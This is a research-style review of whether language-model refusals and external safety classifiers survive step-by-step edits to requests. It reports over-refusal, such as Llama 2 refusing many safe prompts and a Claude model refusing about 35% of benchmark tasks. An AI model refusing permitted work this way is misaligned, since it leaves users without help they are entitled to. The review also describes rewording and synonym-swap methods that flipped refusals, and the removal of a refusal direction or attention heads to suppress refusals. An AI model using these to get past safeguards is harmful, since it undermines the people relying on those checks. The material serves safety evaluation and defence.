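# Do a Language Model's Refusals Survive Step-by-Step Changes to the Input? A Comparison with External Safety Classifiers

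## What it means for a refusal to survive an edit

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Companies that offer one as an assistant train it further to decline some requests, such as a request for a letter that threatens a neighbour with violence. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines and gives no substantive help. People who still want the help can reword the request, put it in code, surround it with other text or spread it over several messages, and sometimes the model then answers. Many developers therefore add an external classifier (also called a guard model), a separate model that labels a prompt, a reply or both as harmful or harmless. The question of how well either safeguard withstands such changes concerns both its behaviour and the computation behind it.

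### How a model computes a reply

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token (*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, 2024). The software then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This process produces refusals in the same way as any other reply.

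The computation runs through a stack of layers, several dozen in a typical assistant. For each token position the model maintains a vector (a long list of numbers) known as the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. In slightly simplified notation, the update at layer l is

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where h is the residual stream, a is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and m is the output of a small network called the MLP. An attention head copies information from earlier token positions into the current one. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states the division of labour exactly: the MLP processes each position independently, while the heads read the current position and all earlier ones. An edit to a request therefore changes the vectors at the edited words and after them, and attention heads carry the effect forward to the reply.

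Researchers use two main tools to study what happens in between. One is a probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on the model's internal activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a request is harmful. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stresses. Later layers may never use the information, or the probe may have learned to detect something that only correlates with the property, such as alarming vocabulary. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

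Activation patching tests which of a model's activations cause its output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the first and saves its activations, then runs the second while overwriting one activation with the saved one. If the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark. For refusals, the two prompts would be a version of a request that the model refuses and a version that it answers. Patching from the refused run into the answered one tests which activations are sufficient to restore the refusal, and patching the other way tests which are necessary to keep it. The results can differ because, if a refusal needs two components working together, breaking either one stops it, but restoring only one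 doesn't bring it back.

### Where refusals and flags come from

A language model does not consistently refuse requests after pretraining alone. Safety training teaches it to refuse by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine the network's computations. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5 (2025) describes the traditional method as training a model either to help as fully as possible or to refuse outright, depending on whether policy allows the prompt. OpenAI found this method brittle when users obscured their intent. For GPT-5 it switched to safe-completions, a method that penalises replies that violate policy during training rather than sorting prompts into allowed and disallowed. A model trained this way may give general guidance where an older one would have declined, so a tester has to judge whether the reply gave substantive help and can't just search for "I'm sorry".

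Models seem to have part of what they need to refuse before safety training. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that probes can already distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in base models, while the instruction-tuned versions write refusal into the residual stream more strongly. Other work has isolated a refusal direction in activation space. Removing it reduces refusal, and adding it causes refusal.

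An external classifier checks text without changing the model. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) describes the common arrangement, an input filter. If the classifier judges a query unsafe, the system returns a standard refusal; otherwise, the query goes to the model. An output filter checks the reply before the user receives it. Many classifiers return a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the system blocks the text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how separate external safeguards are from the model's own refusals. The two products have identical weights, but Fable, which is on general release, has additional safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

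### Changing the input and changing the weights

Anyone with access to a model's weights can change them. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) surveys ways to do this, including further training on a few harmful examples. *TamperBench* (2026) also tests training on harmless data, to simulate accidental damage. After a successful change, the model may answer the exact request it used to refuse.

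Editing an input does not change the model's weights. If the original wording is restored, the model computes the same probabilities as before, so the refusal returns. An edit can therefore only produce an input on which safety training does not lead to refusal; it cannot remove or disable that training. The weakness existed before anyone found the edit, and it is useful to ask where the computation on the edited input diverges from the one that ended in a refusal.

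### Edit paths, first flips and neighbourhoods

An edit is one change to the text the model reads: a replaced word, an added phrase, a new encoding, an extra turn. An edit path is a sequence of inputs x₀, x₁, …, xₙ in which each differs from the one before by one edit. Three yes-or-no functions describe what happens along it:

- h(x) = 1 if the request in x is still harmful;
- r(x) = 1 if the model refuses x;
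- c(x) = 1 if the classifier flags x.

A flip is a change from refusal to partial or full compliance after an edit. The first flip occurs at the smallest k for which r(xₖ₋₁) = 1 and r(xₖ) = 0. The inputs xₖ₋₁ and xₖ differ by a single edit, but the model refuses only xₖ₋₁, which makes them a natural pair for activation patching.

The definition assumes that r has a fixed value for each input, but r can vary between replies to the same input. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and drew 20 replies to each prompt, varying the random seed and the temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is). With no edit, 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, received different verdicts on different draws. At temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, 5%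 to 12% still did, although some of that came from inconsistency in the model that judged the replies. An experimenter who draws only one reply per step may therefore place the first flip too early or too late. The experimenter needs a rule, such as drawing ten replies per step and setting r = 1 only if all ten are refusals. A majority rule would probably be too lenient for a security test, because an attacker can send the same text again.

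A neighbourhood is a set of variants each made directly from one starting prompt, whereas each prompt on a path is made from the one before it. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) tested 25 such variants of each refused prompt, and a small share drew partial or full compliance. A neighbourhood shows how common failures are one edit away from x₀. On a path the changes accumulate, so x₈ may look little like x₀ even though no single step was large. A model could therefore refuse all 25 neighbours of a prompt and still comply at the third step of a path. Steps also vary in size, since one edit may substitute a synonym and another may apply a cipher, so the number of steps a refusal lasts is meaningful only when compared with another result on the same path.

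### A ten-step example

Suppose x₀ asks for the threatening letter. The first eight edits swap words, soften the tone and add background, but the letter would still threaten the neighbour. The ninth edit removes the threat, leaving a stern complaint about noise, and the tenth adds a date. Suppose also that the model refuses up to step 6 and the classifier, used as an input filter, flags the request up to step 4.

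| Steps | Harmful (h) | Model refuses (r) | Classifier flags (c) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | yes | yes | yes | both correct |
| 5–6 | yes | yes | no | classifier fails, model still refuses |
| 7–8 | yes | no | no | both fail, the threat gets written |
| 9–10 | no | no | no | both correct, the complaint gets written |

The first flip comes at step 7, two steps after the classifier's first miss. At steps 5 and 6, only the classifier fails, and the model still refuses. At steps 7 and 8, both fail. The classifier catches five of the nine harmful inputs, but the model already refuses those five and two others, so the two together still stop only seven. If the classifier had flagged every input through step 8, it would have caught both of the model's failures.

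The model misses 2/9 of the harmful inputs and the classifier misses 4/9. If these failures were independent, about 10% of the harmful inputs would get past both, but because the failures overlap, 22% do. An output filter might do better here, since it would examine the finished letter, which is a threat however mildly someone asked for it.

The model should answer at step 9 because the request is no longer harmful. A tester who counted every answer after x₀ as a broken refusal would report four failures when there are two. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) makes this point more generally for image classifiers. It compares a classifier's label with the true label, which is set by an "oracle", in practice a group of people. A sensitivity error occurs when the classifier's decision changes but the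 true label does not, as at step 7. An invariance error occurs when the true label changes but the decision does not, as would happen if the model refused the noise complaint.

Training against the first error can make the second worse. Tramèr and colleagues took a classifier of handwritten digits that was proven to keep its correct label on 87% of test images under any change up to a certain size. They then made changes within that size that caused people to see a different digit. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images altered automatically and on 12% of those altered by hand. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that building a distance measure that always places inputs with the same true label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. For text, this suggests that counting changed words cannot replace judging h at every step.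 *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) applies the same idea to testing, using small edits that experts choose because they change the correct answer.

### Why harmless inputs belong in the comparison

A classifier that flagged every text would be right on steps 0 to 8 and wrong only on steps 9 and 10. The same holds for a model that refuses everything, so a count of surviving refusals means little without knowing how often the model refuses, or the classifier flags, harmless inputs.

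Models differ widely in how often they refuse harmless requests. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built about 10,000 prompts and paraphrases, screened to be harmless but close to risky topics, and gave them to several models under a fixed safety instruction. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 1.9% of them and Llama 2 13B refused 62.2%. Llama's refusals of harmful requests might well survive many edits, but much of that would be due to its general tendency to refuse.

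Guard models vary as much. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 of them and found that the ShieldGemma series and LlamaGuard-2 raised false alarms far more often than they missed unsafe content, while PolyGuard-8B kept both rates between 9% and 10% when judging prompts. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, by contrast, OpenAI's moderation service raised almost no false alarms but blocked only 46% of harmful medical queries. Developers now tend to report both kinds of error. OpenAI's 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra covers both the safe handling of unsafe requests and unnecessary refusals of harmless ones, and Anthropic says Fable 5.1's classifiers will continue to block some benign uses. Such false alarms affected an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, which refused about 35% of the tasks in one agent benchmark, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. The model flagged science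 questions as biology or cybersecurity and handed them to another model.

The threshold affects both rates. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested a scoring classifier called Jev in front of a small model that refused few prompts by itself. The paper counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as an answer; a co-author read 40 such answers and found 34 harmful. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier reduced the share of harmful prompts answered from 73.2% to 2.4%, but raised the share of safe prompts left unanswered from 1.2% to 10.8%. The blocked questions included "What is suicide?" In a second set-up, the classifier blocked only the highest-scoring prompts outright and checked the model's replies to those in the middle range. Compared with the first set-up, this lowered the share of safe prompts left unanswered to 4.0% but raised the share of harmful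 prompts answered to 5.6%.

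## Small rewordings of requests that a model has refused

A simple way to test a refusal is to reword the request slightly and send it again. Thomas Heverin did this more than 3,200 times with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o for *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, published in January 2026.

### Twenty-five variants of each prompt

Heverin wrote requests for malicious items, including ransomware notes, keyloggers (programs that secretly record typing) and other malware, and kept the ones that the model refused. That left 66 base prompts for GPT-4.1 and 65 for GPT-4o. Heverin then made 25 variants of each base prompt from five families of edit:

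- role framing gives the model an identity, such as researcher;
- magnitude scaling changes the scope or the level of detail;
- constraint insertion adds limits, for example that the description stay high-level;
- conditional framing makes the request hypothetical;
- abstraction pressure moves the request from procedures towards concepts.

Heverin coded each reply by hand as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Partial compliance meant the model declined but still gave meaningful information about the item.

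| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Variants scored | 1,649 | 1,625 |
| Refusal | 94.72% | 95.63% |
| Partial compliance | 1.70% | 0.98% |
| Full compliance | 3.58% | 3.38% |
| Base prompts with at least one flip | 31.8% | 27.7% |
| Flip rate, ransomware text | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Flip rate, keylogger code | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Flip rate, other or mixed items | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| Flip rate, malware code | 0% | 0% |

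Both models refused about 19 variants in 20. Requests for the text of a ransomware note flipped most often, and requests for malware code never did. These differences may rest on very few prompts. The paper doesn't report how many base prompts the rates come from, and the ransomware-note rates of 24% and 16% are what six and four flips among the 25 variants of a single prompt would produce. The study didn't run an external classifier on the variants, so it can't show whether one would have caught the flips.

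### The flips cluster on a minority of prompts

If every variant had the same chance q of flipping, independently of the others, the chance that a base prompt flips at least once in 25 variants would be

1 − (1 − q)²⁵

For GPT-4o, q is 4.37%, so by the formula 67% of the base prompts should flip, or about 44 of 65, but only 18 did. For GPT-4.1, q is 5.28%, so 74% should flip, or 49 of 66, but only 21 did.

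The flips were concentrated in a minority of the prompts. GPT-4o's 71 flips fell on 18 prompts, an average of almost four each, so about 16% of the variants of those prompts got through. It refused all 25 variants of the other 47 prompts. GPT-4.1's 87 flips fell on 21 prompts, and it refused every variant of the other 45. The average flip rate of about 5% describes neither group of prompts well. It is also a poor guide to how many variants a tester needs. If four of a prompt's 25 variants flip, a random sample of five variants will miss all four 38% of the time.

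Heverin concludes that a few fragile prompts did not cause the differences between types of item, because the differences persisted in a regression that accounted for several variants sharing a base prompt. But such a regression only corrects the estimates of uncertainty for repeated measurements. It can't show that fragility is widespread, and the counts above show that most prompts never flipped.

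The paper also proposes a measure of instability, refusal boundary entropy. It is the Shannon entropy of the three outcomes:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of replies that are refusals, partial compliance or full compliance. H is 0 when all replies fall into one category and reaches its maximum, log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585, when the three are equally common. For all of GPT-4o's variants together, the three terms are 0.062 + 0.066 + 0.165 = 0.293. GPT-4.1 scores 0.346, and about two thirds of the gap comes from its more frequent partial compliance.

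The pooled figure depends only on the three overall shares, so it would be the same if the flips were spread evenly over all the prompts. Entropy computed separately for each base prompt does reflect clustering, and its median was zero for both models. But it doesn't distinguish a safe prompt from a dangerous one. A prompt with 24 refusals and one full compliance scores 0.24, the same as a prompt with one refusal and 24 full compliances. The number of flips per prompt is easier to interpret.

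### Correct answers and chance

The paper describes the edits as preserving meaning, but three of the five families of edits can change what the user receives. For example, someone who asks for a high-level description of a keylogger, without operational detail, is asking for less than a working keylogger. Answering may then be the correct response, as at step 9 of the ten-step example, but the coding rules may still record it as partial compliance because they count explanations and summaries as leaked information.

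In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) took 265 cases in which a commercial model sometimes refused a request for something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote each as a request for an explanation of the same topic. Each rewritten request was tried four times, and 263 of them drew no refusal that both judges agreed on. Jordan calculates that about 29 would have drawn no such refusal if the rewriting had made no difference. The original requests came from benign and controversial prompts that the models already answered some of the time, so refusals of requests as plainly malicious as Heverin's might survive rewording more often.

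Heverin found only a weak association between the family of edit and the outcome. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1, was 0.079 for GPT-4o and 0.088 for GPT-4.1. These low values don't rule out the problem, because V tends to stay small when flips are rare. If each family supplied five variants per prompt, and one family produced 29 of GPT-4o's 71 flips while the others produced 10 or 11 each, its variants would flip almost three times as often as the rest, but V would still be about 0.079. Settling the matter would require judging h for each variant.

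Some flips may also be due to chance and could have occurred with the original wording. Heverin checked that each base prompt drew a refusal before including it, but reports no repeat runs of the unedited prompts, no temperature setting and no second coder.

Larsen's repeated draws give an idea of how large that variation can be. Under the scoring closest to Heverin's, which groups partial with full compliance, an average of 17.8% of unedited prompts changed verdict at least once in 20 draws. Heverin's figures for 25 edited variants are 27.7% and 31.8%. Larsen's figure should not be subtracted from these, because Larsen used smaller models and different requests. In one of those models, 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies agreed, compared with 22% of requests about hacking. The proper baseline would be 25 runs of each of Heverin's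 base prompts without edits.

More recent models also respond inconsistently to the same prompt. In August 2026, Jordan took prompts that six commercial models had refused, excluding the most harmful ones, and sent each prompt four more times. The share of prompts that drew both refusals and answers ranged from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 sol to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures depend heavily on how replies are counted when the two judges disagreed. Under the most permissive rule, the range is 21.8% to 34.5%.

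Heverin's variants form a neighbourhood, but an earlier study followed edit paths. In *Counterfactual Explainable Incremental Prompt Attack Analysis on Large Language Models*, Shu, Jin and colleagues (2024) changed words, characters or sentences for up to 50 rounds, building each prompt from the previous one. They tested older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. More prompts succeeded with edits than without, but the success rate rose and then fell over the rounds, probably in part because later changes damaged the meaning. A refusal late in a path may therefore mean only that the prompt is no longer a coherent request.

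### Replacing a single word

No one appears to have repeated Heverin's test on the leading models of late 2026. The closest recent work, *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026), uses eight open models of up to 27 billion parameters. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita replaced one word in each prompt with a synonym that had no harmful associations, choosing the word that their method identified as contributing most to the refusal. As a control, they made a separate edit that replaced a word with little influence on refusal. They drew ten replies to each version, including the original. This design can separate the effect of the chosen word from chance and from the effect of changing any word.

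Among prompts that the models had refused, the replacement lowered the refusal rate by 8 to 23 percentage points on harmful prompts, depending on the model, and by 3 to 28 points on harmless ones. The control edit changed the rate on the harmless prompts by at most 2 points. Refusals in these models therefore depend partly on individual words, even when the request stays the same.

The edit worked for only 64% of the harmful prompts; for about a quarter, no synonym kept the meaning without sounding harmful. Language models, not people, checked that the substitutes preserved the meaning. The harmfulness of the replies, as scored by a separate classifier, rose by at most 0.04, much less than refusals fell. Many of the replies that no longer contained a refusal probably gave little harmful help, so the drop in refusals overstates the increase in danger.

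### Edits that make a request harmless

A small edit can also make a request harmless while leaving it sounding harmful. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, 25 for each of ten kinds of resemblance, such as words with two meanings, figures of speech and violence in video games. It also contains 200 unsafe prompts, made by minimally editing the safe ones. For example, "kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program, becomes "kill a person". A model that decides by the word "kill" alone will either refuse both requests or answer both, so it will get one of them wrong.

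In 2023 the models differed greatly. With Meta's original system prompt, Llama 2 70B fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that placed violent or criminal language in a safe context, such as a game. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14% of the safe prompts. Mistral 7B fully refused only 0.8% of the safe prompts, but also complied with even the most unsafe ones. GPT-4 came closest to the intended behaviour, fully refusing 6.4% of the safe prompts and all but one of the unsafe ones.

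Röttger and colleagues attribute the false refusals to lexical overfitting, an excessive sensitivity to certain words. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that adding a single alarming word to the end of harmless prompts that one of their models almost never refused raised its refusal rate by 37 percentage points on average. But in nearly all of those refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so it may have been misinterpreting an ambiguous prompt as well as reacting to the word itself.

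The six current models that Jordan tested refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest, so it can no longer distinguish between good models. They refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts.

Jordan also separated the models' own refusals from blocks by the providers' external classifiers. Anthropic's Opus 5 refused 790 of 7,664 prompts, and a classifier blocked another 794. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of safe prompts that sound harmful, the classifier blocked 17.4% and the model refused 6.2%. Anyone who tests a commercial model without separating the two may attribute a classifier's mistakes to the model. If editing a prompt changes whether it gets an answer, either the model or the classifier could be the cause.

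An overall rate of false refusals also doesn't show whether a model treats similar prompts alike. Anonto and colleagues compared each harmless prompt that a model refused with the five most similar prompts that it accepted. For a refused prompt r and an accepted prompt a, they computed

CS(a, r) = w₁D + w₂P + w₃U

where D is the average difference between the vectors for the two prompts' tokens, P is the difference in the probabilities that the model gives those tokens, and U is the difference in how predictable the model finds each prompt as a whole. The weights add up to 1. The confusion index of r is the average of CS over its five neighbours, and the confusion rate is the share of refused prompts whose index exceeds a threshold.

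Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of prompts, 4.65% and 4.66%, but their confusion rates were 40.88% and 0.40%. Despite the similar refusal rates, the models differed greatly in which prompts they refused, though this difference may not be inconsistency. The score rises as the model processes a refused prompt and its accepted neighbour more differently, so a high score may partly mean that the two were not close paraphrases.

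One solution is to control how far each rewording departs from the original. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) uses three levels of rewording to study false refusals. The first keeps every entity, event and action, the second may drop one of them, and the third may drop any number. Only the first is meant to leave what is being asked unchanged. Grading Heverin's rewordings in the same way would make the flips easier to interpret.

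### Training on pairs from both sides

Training a model to reject more toxic prompts may also make it falsely refuse more prompts that only sound toxic (*Discern Truth from Falsehood*, 2026). López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues measured this with Qwen3-8B in *Safety for Whom?* (2026). They wanted the model to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda but keep answering other political questions.

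Training on refusals alone raised the refusal rate for the targeted requests from 9.47% to 84.75%. It also reduced the share of unsafe replies on three general safety benchmarks from 26.26% to 0.14%. But it raised the refusal rate for XSTest's safe prompts from 2% to 74%.

López-Ávila and colleagues then used pairs of prompts close to the boundary. From each harmful training prompt, they generated a harmful paraphrase, which the model should refuse, and a harmless request on the same topic, which it should answer. In a separate comparison, they added about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to the refusal data. During training, a penalty kept the model's output on these prompts close to that of the original model. They tested the result on 1,539 other pairs:

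| | Without harmless boundary prompts | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmless prompts | 32.94% | 4.16% |
| Refusals of harmful prompts | 91.88% | 87.72% |

The training reduced false refusals from 507 prompts to 64, but the number of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse rose from 125 to 189. It removed about seven false refusals for each additional harmful request that the model failed to refuse. This ratio holds only if harmful and harmless requests are equally common. If only 1% of requests near the boundary were harmful, it would be almost 700 to one.

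The loss on harmful requests is more serious because an attacker can send several paraphrases. If each attempt succeeded independently, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would rise from 57% to 73%. The increase would be smaller if failures clustered on a few requests, as they did in Heverin's data. The experiment covers one topic and mainly one model, and López-Ávila and colleagues had not fully checked the test prompts for near-duplicates of the training prompts, so the improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar requests.

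## Where a model turns recognition of harm into refusal

Rewording tests record only the model's reply, so they can't show why changing one word to a synonym turns a refusal into an answer. The model may no longer represent the request as harmful, or it may still do so and not refuse. Researchers have tried to distinguish these two failures by measuring and changing the activations of open models.

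### The refusal direction

Much of this work builds on a method from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 13 chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At each layer they recorded the residual stream at the tokens that follow the instruction. These tokens belong to the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. For layer l and token position i, the difference in means is

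r(i, l) = μ(i, l) − ν(i, l)

where μ is the average activation over the harmful instructions and ν the average over the harmless ones. This gives one candidate vector per layer and position. Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate that controlled refusal best on a separate set of prompts while changing the model's other behaviour least.

To add the direction, they replaced each activation x at the chosen layer with x + r. To remove it, they used

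x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x)

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. This subtracts the part of x that lies along r̂ and leaves the rest alone: if x is (3, 4) and r̂ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). They did this at every layer and every token position.

The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer and often gave unsafe replies. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless instructions. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous.

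Removing the direction worked better in some cases than in others. In a further test of 159 harmful requests, Llama 2 70B without the direction complied with 62.9% when it had no system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), but with only 4.4% when it had its default one. Qwen 72B complied with 79.2% without its system prompt and 78.0% with it. Something other than this direction can therefore sustain a refusal in Llama 2. Llama 2's default system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but Arditi and colleagues found signs that the wording alone did not explain the difference.

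The method also doesn't establish whether the direction represents harmfulness or refusal. The model refused the harmful instructions but not the harmless ones, so the difference between the averages could reflect either.

### Harm and refusal at different token positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (NeurIPS 2025), separated recognition of harm from refusal by studying models' mistakes. They collected harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless requests that it had refused, and compared their activations with those of correctly handled requests. They made the comparison at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the template that follows it.

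The model's activations grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and by the coming response at the last token of the template. Activations for harmful requests that the model answered were closer to those for other harmful requests at the first token, but closer to those for answered harmless requests at the second. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. The model has processed the whole request by both tokens, so the difference must arise from what it computes between them. An edit can cause a failure at either point.

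Each token yields its own direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction is about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. *HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions in safety-trained models.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues devised a test in which the two should have opposite effects. They described a user's request, such as making a cake, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

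*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* concludes that the refusal direction does not alter the model's judgement of harm. The test supports a weaker claim, because "No" is both the correct answer about the cake and a word that often opens a refusal. In the paper's example of a user who wants to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction also produced "No", although the correct answer was "Certainly", so the direction may simply favour the word "No". A commenter on the research team's forum summary of the same name raised the related objection that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The team agreed that the direction may work at a shallow level, by prompting words of refusal.

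Like this test, the grouping at the two tokens points to two separate signals. According to the summary, the harmfulness direction varies more between categories of harm than the refusal direction does, and some attack prompts weaken the refusal signal while leaving much of the harm signal in place.

### From a harm signal to a refusal in three models

Models can recognise the same sensitive subject and respond to it differently. Earlier work by Greg Frank, summarised in *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), tested four models in Chinese on politically sensitive subjects. Probes identified the sensitive prompts with 94% to 99% accuracy in all four. Yet Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94% of its replies, GLM-4-9B gave accurate answers in 88%, and Phi-4-mini was evasive in 59%. Frank uses the term "routing" for the computation between recognition and response.

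To find the components responsible, Frank used 120 pairs of prompts in each of three models: Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. Each pair consists of a sensitive prompt and a matched control. Frank combined four methods to answer different questions.

Output attribution finds the components that push the output towards a refusal directly. The final residual stream is a sum, so it splits into one contribution from each component. The attribution of component c is

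A(c) = x(c) · d

where x(c) is the component's contribution at the last prompt token, after rescaling, and d points from the first word of an ordinary answer towards typical refusal words. Frank subtracts the value on the control prompt from the value on the sensitive prompt. Among Qwen3-8B's 1,152 attention heads, head 25 in layer 35 came first in an initial run on 24 pairs. Head 17 in layer 17, which later tests singled out as the likely trigger, ranked 149th in that run and 292nd on all 120 pairs.

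It ranks so low because attribution ignores indirect effects. Suppose an early head writes a signal that has no direct effect on the choice of word, and a later head responds to that signal by adding 10 units in favour of "Sorry". Attribution assigns 10 to the later head and 0 to the early head, even though removing the early head would also remove the 10 units. Frank calls the early head a gate and the later heads amplifiers.

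Directional intervention changes an activation and measures the effect. Frank took the opening of the model's answer to each control prompt and measured how improbable the model found that text after the sensitive prompt, as an average negative log probability ℓ. The gap between the two prompts is

G = ℓ(s) − ℓ(c)

where s is the sensitive prompt and c the control. An intervention that shrinks G makes the ordinary answer more likely after the sensitive prompt. Frank weakened each head's signal along a direction that distinguishes sensitive prompts from controls. In Qwen3-8B, head 7 in layer 22 had the largest effect, 8.8% of the gap, and the gate came sixth with 1.8%.

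This shows that the signal in those heads can influence the answer. But Frank subtracted five times the signal, which left it reversed and four times as strong as the original, and the model may never produce such an activation on its own.

Activation interchange, a form of activation patching, avoids that problem by using activations that the model did produce. For a head H, Frank calculates

necessity = ℓ(s) − ℓ(s, with H's activation from c)

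sufficiency = ℓ(c, with H's activation from s) − ℓ(c)

and reports both as a share of the gap. A head with both is a candidate gate; a head with necessity but little sufficiency is a candidate amplifier. In Qwen3-8B, head 17 in layer 17 had the strongest combination. The effects were small, but none of 10,000 random reversals of the signs in the data produced as strong a combination in any tested head. Frank tested only the ten heads that ranked highest under directional intervention, so a stronger gate could be among the other 1,142.

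Knockout tests whether later heads depend on the gate. Frank set the gate's output to zero and repeated the attribution for selected later heads.

| Model | Candidate gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | layer 17, head 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | layer 13, head 7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | layer 13, head 2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

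Removing almost any head disturbs the heads after it, so Frank also knocked out ten random heads at similar depths in Qwen3-8B, using 20 pairs. Removing these heads suppressed the later heads by 3.9% on average and 7.7% at most, compared with 10.5% for removing the gate.

In every model, one later head contributed more after the knockout. In Phi-4-mini it was head 13 in layer 16, which Frank elsewhere names as the top amplifier. This result fits poorly with a simple chain in which the gate starts the signal and the amplifiers strengthen it. Attention heads are also only part of the mechanism, since MLPs supplied about 23% of the direct attribution in Qwen3-8B. Frank did not break down the MLPs' role further.

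The Qwen3-8B results have a more basic weakness. The prompts covered 15 politically sensitive subjects, but by an automated count the model refused only 9 of the 120 prompts, eight of them about Tiananmen. So on most pairs, the gap G can't reflect a refusal. Part of it probably reflects the subject, since an answer to the control prompt will usually be off topic after the sensitive one. On the sensitive prompts, the candidate gate attends mainly to the sensitive word, so swapping its activation may also transfer information about the subject. This objection applies less to the knockout test because that test measures words of refusal.

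### What happened to the replies

Changes in internal scores matter for safety only if they change what the model writes. Frank generated 720 replies from Phi-4-mini to 120 safety prompts under six conditions. Annotators judged 33 replies per condition without knowing which condition produced each reply, and agreed on 194 of the 198.

| Heads changed in Phi-4-mini | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 33/33 |
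| The gate alone | 32/33 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30/33 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30/33 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8/33 |
| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14/33 |

Without the gate, Phi-4-mini refused almost as often as before. There were few replies, so the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 8. The ten-head intervention lowered refusals by 76 points. The gate may help start the refusal process, but the model evidently has other ways to refuse, and stopping refusals requires changes across several layers.

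None of the six conditions changed ten randomly chosen heads, so the test can't show how much of the drop comes from disturbing any ten heads. The annotators judged only whether each reply was a refusal, not how much harmful help it gave. In a smaller automated test of Gemma-2-2B, changing whole groups of heads reduced refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30, although the gate and its amplifiers had looked much the same in that model.

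The internal measures also did not predict which prompts would flip. Across the changed conditions in Phi-4-mini, a larger signal along a sensitivity direction correlated with more refusals (r = 0.43), mostly because some interventions reduced both. Within a single condition, the correlation was close to zero (r = −0.09).

Frank ran less thorough screens on nine more models with up to 72 billion parameters and again found a few influential heads in each. In four comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same generation, the strongest single head had less effect in the larger one. Studies of small models may therefore exaggerate how much depends on one head. Frank also found that writing requests in a cipher sharply reduced the gate's measured effect.

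### One direction or many

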